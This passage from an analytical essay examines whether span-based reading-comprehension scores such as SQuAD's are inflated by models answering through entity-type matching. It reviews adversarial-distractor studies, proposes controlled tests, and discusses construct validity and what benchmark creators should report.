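Levy and colleagues say that the first edit exploits entity type matching together with word overlap. No edit targets entity type alone, and the instructions to GPT-4 do not require the false answer to be of the right type. One of the examples they gave GPT-4 even states that the name "Acadian" means Central Park. The table gives F1 scores from 2023.

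| Model | SQuAD original | SQuAD edited | NewsQA original | NewsQA edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 69.8 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 22.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 91.5 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 50.5 |

GPT-3.5's large losses are partly due to the method, which selected edits that misled it. As a control for GPT-4, the researchers had it extend each SQuAD passage and rephrase the answer sentence without trying to exploit a shortcut. Its F1 still fell 8.2 points, to 79.2. Ordinary rewriting could therefore explain that much of the 17.6 points GPT-4 lost on ShortcutQA, and the misleading cues account for about nine.

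A further experiment tested the added sentence and the edits around the answer separately. It used another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer. The score fell from 81.8% to 72.2% with the added sentence alone, to 78.5% with the other edits alone, and to 58.5% with both. The combined loss of 23.3 points is almost twice the sum of the separate losses. We would expect this if the model chooses between candidate answers partly by their context, because the changes together make the false answer's context look better and the true answer's look worse.

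### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The models in ShortcutQA are several generations old. More recent tests show that language models can still lose accuracy when a passage contains unfamiliar names or misleading text, but these tests provide less evidence about answer types.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with fictitious ones of the same type. For each text, they wrote 12 questions and made ten fictitious versions. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families. All nine scored lower on the fictitious versions than on the originals when a question required calculation or inference and its answer changed with the text.

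The study also has extractive questions, whose answers are stated in the text. The table shows the change in three of the smaller models' scores on these questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Answer replaced | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −9.3 | −1.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −6.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0 | −2.2 |

In the "answer replaced" column, the first and third losses are statistically significant, and the second is just short of significance. None of the losses is significant when the answer stayed the same. An unfamiliar answer therefore seems to cause more trouble than an unfamiliar passage, although the two columns use different questions. When models failed on a fictitious passage, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so simple recall does not explain most of the errors.

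Like Yan and colleagues' test, this one replaces names without adding competing names. It shows that familiarity with names still matters in 2026, but a model could pass it by type matching. Unfamiliar names would not necessarily prevent that, since *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) concludes that language models can recognise entity types without relying on memorised labels for particular names.

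*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a name of the right type is enough. Setiawan gave three language models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, each with five passages, and told them to decline if the passages did not contain enough information. In one condition, all the passages were on related subjects but none contained the answer. In another, a program had replaced the answer in one passage with something of the same type. For a question about who sang a particular song, the program changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer".

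The models answered at most 3% of questions in the first condition. Related passages about singers and songs would usually name several people, so a model that chose any person named in the passage should have answered far more often. Setiawan did not control which types of name these passages contained, but the result suggests that even small language models can reject a name that has the right type but does not answer the question, at least when told they may decline.

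In the second condition, the models answered 41.6% of questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name. Repeating it is a serious weakness in a system that should give true answers, but it is poor evidence of a shortcut in reading, because a person who relied on the altered passage would also answer "Anne Archer".

The ability to decline may not extend to other kinds of models and questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) cites earlier findings that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are worse at declining unanswerable questions.

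Other recent tests add whole passages or sentences. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that a language model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when it was given a passage that conflicted with the right answer, and to 24.6% when the passage was written to mislead. These results don't show how much of either drop depended on the type of any names in the passages.

Extra text can lower scores much less when it isn't designed to mislead. *Bactrainus* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 models on questions that need several facts. Giving them the full paragraphs instead of only the necessary facts lowered F1 by 2.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. But when the text also included all the distracting paragraphs, the larger model lost a greater share of its score than the smaller one.

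These results are not a current equivalent of AddSent's 39-point drop, because the tests use different questions and kinds of interference, and most of the models are small.

### A test that isolates answer type

A cleaner test would keep the question and the answer sentence fixed and change only the number and type of the other names. The question about when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system would be a good starting point because its passage has only one date, "November 2014". If Sugawara and colleagues' small samples are typical, about a fifth of SQuAD questions have a single candidate, so there should be enough questions for the test.

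Each passage would receive four extra sentences that share no important words with the question. Every sentence would have three versions:

- **Same type:** "The choir sang in May 2012."
- **Other type:** "The choir sang in Chicago."
- **No name:** "The choir sang in the rain."

The researchers would then vary how many of the four sentences contain a date or a place, and use the version without a name for the rest. All the passages would have nearly the same length, and the answer sentence would stay in the same position. If adding dates lowers the score but adding places doesn't, other possible answers of the right type distract the model. If both lower the score equally, extra names distract the model regardless of type.

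Dates might be more distracting than places whatever the question. To check this, the test should also include "where" questions on passages that name only one place. For these questions, the added places, rather than the added dates, would match the answer's type.

The model in the earlier example answers 80% of questions from the text and guesses by type on the rest. With k added names of the right type, its expected score is 80 + 20/(k + 1).

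| Added names of the right type | Type matching only (%) | 80% from the text, 20% by type (%) | Everything from the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 33 | 87 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 84 | 100 |

Adding names of another type would leave all three scores at 100%. Real models also make other errors, so the important measure is the difference between their scores with the two kinds of addition. If a model scored 90% with four places added and 82% with four dates added, the eight-point difference would suggest that it guessed by type on about 10% of the questions (8 ÷ 0.8). Adding only one date should then lower the score by about five points. A very different drop would mean that the model was not guessing at random among the dates.

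A model that matches both type and context might pass this test, because the choir sentences have nothing in common with the question. A second set should therefore repeat the question's wording, with sentences such as "Hackers got into another company's e-mail system in May 2012" and "Hackers got into another company's e-mail system in Chicago". If only the May 2012 sentence lowers the score, the model probably uses type to limit the candidates and context to choose among them. If the Chicago sentence also lowers it, and the model answers a "when" question with "Chicago", the model has given shared words more weight than type.

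People should take the same test, since extra dates might also confuse a careful reader. For language models, the passages should use fictitious names and dates, as in *MemoReason*, so that a model cannot answer from a memorized date for the real attack instead of choosing among the dates in the passage.

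## What type matching implies for the validity of span scores

Even if we knew exactly how often a model answers by type, we would still have to decide what its span score shows about comprehension. Test designers call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability people take it to measure. An exact-match score of 84 means only that the model's span matched a reference answer on 84% of the questions. Concluding that the model understands what it reads takes further evidence. The score may be much better support for a narrower claim, such as that the model can find dates in encyclopedia articles.

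*Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) applies the psychologist Samuel Messick's six aspects of construct validity to reading tests for machines. The last column of the table applies them to span scores.

| Aspect | Evidence needed | Possible weakness of a span score |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The questions cover the whole ability | Few questions about causes or motives |
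| Substantive | Test-takers reach their answers by the intended process | A system can find the only date without reading the rest |
| Structural | The scoring reflects the parts of the ability | One average combines very different questions |
| Generalisability | Results hold for other tests and settings | Scores fall on other datasets |
| External | Scores relate to other measures as expected | A good score may not carry over to other language tasks |
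| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable results | A misleading sentence can change the answer |

Type matching mainly threatens the substantive aspect, which the researchers consider the most important for explaining reading comprehension.

### Two standards for a reading test

Sugawara and colleagues base their account of comprehension on a three-level psychological model of human reading. The surface structure consists of words and grammar. The textbase consists of the statements in a text and the local connections between them. The situation model is a coherent picture of everything the text describes, including times, places, causes and intentions. They define comprehension as building the situation model that best explains the text and the reader's background knowledge.

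One of their examples is a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps, wanders off and finally goes into a forest. The question "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" should test the textbase, because a reader has to work out who "she" is and recognise the climb as an escape. But the researchers point out that a system might answer "forest" just by looking for a place. Another question, which asks what would have happened if the mother had been awake, tests the situation model, and no span in the story answers it.

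In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) start from the content of the passage instead. For a story, they want a system to know where everything is, what happens in what order, what causes each event and why the characters act as they do. They argue that most datasets have no such plan. For some datasets, workers ask whatever they like, and people rarely ask about things they find obvious. Others are made up of questions chosen because they look hard, which the researchers compare to training as a sprinter by copying whatever gym exercises look difficult. They also object to the span format because it excludes questions about events that a text implies without stating.

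The two standards lead to different verdicts on the *Scholastic* question, where the passage contains only one date. For Dunietz and colleagues, the number of inference steps a fact requires does not matter, so an easy question about when the magazine began would be acceptable in a test that also covered the rest of the passage. Their main complaint about SQuAD would be that it lacks this coverage. For Sugawara and colleagues, the question is poor even in a thorough test, because a reader could answer it correctly without connecting "come out" with "begun". Adding a second date to the passage would meet this objection but would not improve the test's coverage.

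The standards also suit different uses. Dunietz and colleagues accept that current tests may be good enough for a chatbot that looks up answers in product documentation, but they want more from a system that compares a client's story with the law. The chatbot's developer might reasonably rely on a SQuAD score that would be useless to the developer of the legal tool.

Dunietz and colleagues tried their approach on two stories from RACE, a set of English exam questions. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions in 98 groups, most of them pairs that asked for the same information in different words. XLNet, a language model from 2019, answered 37% of the individual questions correctly but got every question right in only 20% of the groups. Two people averaged 96% and 93% on the same two measures. If we treat every group as a pair, then when XLNet answered one version correctly, it answered the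 other correctly only about 54% of the time (20/37).

Rewording a question is a good way to catch a model that depends on particular words, but it would not catch type matching. If the *Scholastic* question became "In what year was the magazine founded?", a system that looks for dates would find the same date and appear consistent.

### The argument step by step

The argument that type matching makes span scores misleading goes like this:

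1. A system can answer many questions by type.
2. Models answer those questions that way.
3. Answering by type is not comprehension.
4. Span scores therefore overstate how well models comprehend.

A system can answer only a minority of SQuAD questions by matching type alone. Judging from the hand-checked samples, about 21% have only one candidate of the right type. Models answered 17.9% when Wu and colleagues gave them only the passage and the question word. For most questions, a system also has to match context to choose between candidates.

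A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the combination is still shallow and, going by Weissenborn and colleagues' analysis of FastQA, appears to solve at least 60% of SQuAD. But this changes the argument, because the 60% includes questions whose answers are not names or dates, and the combination depends on finding the right part of the passage, which is closer to reading than picking out a date is.

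Models could reach correct answers through either type matching or careful reading. When Mikula and colleagues compared groups of questions, BERT's gap for matching entities was only about two points larger than people's. However, misleading sentences with false names have led many models away from correct answers.

Sen and Saffari negated questions, changing "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and scored BERT's responses against the original answers. After training on Natural Questions, BERT scored 68.9 F1, compared with 73.5 before the change. Negation leaves the answer type and nearly all the other words intact, so a system that used only type and context matching would behave like this. But a person might also answer "Rollo" and assume the question contained a mistake, since passages seldom list the people who were not leaders.

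The evidence therefore supports the claim that some models answer some questions by type matching, but it does not show that they do so for most of the questions that type matching could answer.

**Does answering by type count as comprehension?** People use answer types too, and Sugawara and colleagues count recognising names as part of the surface structure, the lowest of their three levels of comprehension. They also observe that a pattern is a bias if it holds only in one dataset, but common-sense knowledge if it holds in everyday experience. By that criterion, the link between "who" and people is knowledge, while the fact that a passage names only one person is an accident of the dataset.

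So type matching is part of comprehension, but some questions require no other part. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model can answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, the model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. They treat only the first as a harmful shortcut. To tell the two apart, they have language models answer without the question and then guess what it was. They flag the item if the answer is right but the guessed question is wrong.

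Something similar could work for spans. After a system marks "September 1876", a tester could ask what happened that month. A careful reader could say that the magazine began, but a system that had only looked for a date would have no basis for an answer. Sugawara and colleagues similarly suggest asking who escaped, and from where, before asking where the princess went. A model might read more closely for the follow-up than it did for the original question, so a good answer would be stronger evidence that it can understand the passage than that it did so when choosing the span.

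A related objection, which is correct, is that an easy question can still be valid. A question is easy if most readers get it right, and it is invalid for a given purpose if people or systems without the relevant ability also get it right. A question about a passage with two clearly described dates may be easy for every careful reader, yet a system that picks one of the dates at random will be wrong half the time. Easy questions can be mistaken for invalid ones. When Sugawara and colleagues checked samples from 12 datasets in 2018, they excluded questions with a single candidate from their "valid" category, along with unsolvable and ambiguous ones. Single-candidate questions are solvable, however, and they are valid for testing whether a system can recognise a date.

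The other three claims do not imply that span scores overstate comprehension, because a model that answers by matching entity types might also have been able to answer by reading. The size of any overstatement depends on what the model would have scored by reading.

### A worked example

Suppose a system could answer 40% of the questions in a test by type alone. A model scores 90 on those questions and 80 on the rest, so its overall score is:

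0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 80 = 36 + 48 = 84

The obvious estimate is that the shortcut added four points, because the model scored 80 where type was not enough. But this assumes that the two groups of questions would be equally hard without the shortcut. Human scores on the same two groups help to check that assumption. If people and models find the same questions naturally harder, and by the same number of points, then:

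inflation = share solvable by type × (model's gap − human gap)

The table shows three possible sets of human scores.

| | Solvable by type | Rest | All | Estimated inflation of the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90 | 80 | 84 | – |
| People, same gap | 95 | 85 | 89 | 0.4 × (10 − 10) = 0 |
| People, smaller gap | 93 | 89 | 90.6 | 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 2.4 |
| People, no gap | 91 | 91 | 91 | 0.4 × (10 − 0) = 4 |

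If people show the same ten-point gap, the second group is probably just harder, and the model's gap is not evidence that a shortcut raised its score. The model is five points behind people on both groups. Equal gaps do not prove that the model read the passages, though. People may also skim for a name when there is only one, in which case the shortcut could have raised their scores as well as the model's.

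If people show no gap, type matching is a good explanation for the model's ten-point gap and natural difficulty is a poor one. The overall scores would then also understate how far the model is behind people, since it is seven points behind overall but 11 points behind on the questions where type is not enough. The four-point difference is an estimate, because the groups may differ in other ways that affect models more than people. Adding competing names to the passages would be a more direct check.

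Comparing gaps in points can also mislead when people score close to 100, because there is little room for a gap. If people score 95 and 90, their gap is five points, and the formula gives an inflation of 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. But their error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, just as the model's doubles from 10% to 20%, so the relative increase in errors on the second group is the same for the model as for people. It is not obvious which scale is right, so it is better to publish all four scores than only the difference between the gaps.

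The example also shows that a score can be weak evidence of comprehension without overstating it. Of the model's 84 points, 36 come from questions it could have answered by type matching. Those points are weak evidence of reading no matter what people score, even if the estimated inflation is zero.

### Should dataset creators discard easy questions?

Sen and Saffari recommend discarding questions that a system can solve trivially, through high word overlap with the passage or by extracting the first named entity. They argue that too many easy questions make us overestimate what a model has learned. They trained five BERT models, each on a different dataset, and at least three of the five correctly answered more than half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 and in Natural Questions.

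Sugawara and colleagues, who had divided datasets into easy and hard questions two years earlier, warn that removing the easy ones may create new biases. They would rather dataset creators think about shortcuts while collecting questions, and write questions with several plausible answers that take reasoning to tell apart.

Discarding questions could create a new bias. Suppose we discard every question whose answer is the first date in its passage. If a remaining "when" question has a date as its answer and its passage contains two dates, the answer must be the second. A system that learned this could answer all such questions without reading. If the passage had three dates, the system's chance of guessing correctly would rise from one in three to one in two.

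Removing easy questions also changes what a test measures. In the 2018 samples from SQuAD, matching words was enough to answer 13 of the 22 valid easy questions but only 5 of the 23 valid hard ones. Background knowledge was needed for 5 of the easy questions and 11 of the hard ones, while combining several sentences was needed for 5 and 4. These samples are small, but they suggest that a test made only of the hard questions would require more background knowledge but not more combining of sentences.

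Filtering questions with a model has a similar problem. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022), paid workers wrote multiple-choice questions, and half of the questions came from workers trying to fool the model UnifiedQA. The table gives accuracy on the valid questions.

| | Ordinary questions | Questions written to fool UnifiedQA | Difference |
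|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 72.4 | 27.1 | −45.3 |
| Average of eight other models | 81.6 | 67.4 | −14.2 |
| People | 89.0 | 85.7 | −3.3 |

The questions were also harder for the other models, and by more than for people, so the method found some general weaknesses. But UnifiedQA, the model the workers were trying to fool, lost about three times as many points as the others, so much of the difficulty was specific to it. A filter based on an NER program could go wrong in the same way, by keeping questions with a single candidate whenever the program failed to recognise the name.

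Adding questions can also introduce shortcuts. For SQuAD 2.0, paid workers wrote unanswerable questions with plausible wrong answers, partly to stop models from relying on types. After training on this dataset, BERT almost never gave the original answer to a negated question, scoring only 2.0 F1. Sen and Saffari attribute this to a pattern in the training data rather than to an understanding of negation, because 85% of the training questions containing "n't" were unanswerable. Balepur and colleagues describe a comparable case in MMLU-Pro, for which a language model wrote additional options that were meant to be wrong. The options lowered accuracy, but some were implausible and others were correct.

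For a test set, labelling easy questions is usually better than discarding them. If researchers label each question by whether a simple rule can solve it, they can report scores with and without the easy questions, and revise the labels when someone finds a fault in the rule. Discarding makes more sense for questions that are ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer. Balepur and colleagues found that removing multiple-choice questions with writing errors changed the ranking of language models by more than chance would explain, so researchers who discard questions should publish the results from before and after.

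### What to publish with a span score

Sugawara and colleagues ended their 2018 study by urging researchers to analyse and report the properties of new datasets. For type matching, four kinds of information would help:

- **The number of candidates for each question.** The report should name the NER program and state whether dates and quantities count. Questions with an answer type that the program cannot recognise, such as foods or occupations, need a group of their own.
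- **The score of a type-only baseline.** This should cover answerable questions separately. On SQuAD 2.0, a baseline can earn much of its score by leaving answers blank.
- **The model's score by number of candidates.** Questions with no candidate, one candidate and several candidates should be in separate groups. Otherwise, a comparison may show only that models do better when the passage contains a name or date to find.
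- **Human scores on the same groups.** These should come from people other than those who supplied the reference answers. Mikula and colleagues calculated theirs from the extra answers already in SQuAD's development set, so for some datasets this requires no new annotation.

The groups also have to be large enough. At an accuracy of about 84%, two groups of 400 questions could differ by five points through chance alone. With 5,000 questions in each group, chance would account for only about 1.4 points. Many of the smaller tests therefore could not detect score inflation of one or two points.

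Sugawara and colleagues would go further and replace the single accuracy figure with a rubric covering different language skills, the intermediate steps towards an answer and resistance to misleading text. That would address more of the six aspects of validity, but it would require new questions and annotation, whereas researchers could add most of the information on candidates to existing datasets with a short program.

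### Span benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

These recommendations still have a practical use. In August 2025, Štefánik and colleagues described SQuAD as the default training dataset for most popular question answering models on Hugging Face. The five models they downloaded for their study, all trained only on SQuAD, together had more than 2.4 million monthly downloads that April. Developers choosing between such models are likely to see a SQuAD score.

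Researchers still used span datasets in 2026, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, and Setiawan used them to study particular weaknesses, mostly in small models. We would learn little about the leading language models from a high SQuAD score, since BERT had already passed the human score in 2018.

Newer tests measure reliability as well as average accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so these figures are weak evidence about how well the models read passages. The scoring method would still suit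 span questions.

The related questions would detect type matching only if they had different answers of the same type. For the Fresno passage, a test could ask for the dates of both the record high and the record low, and give credit only if both answers are right. A system that always marks the first date would score 50% on the individual questions and zero on the pair.
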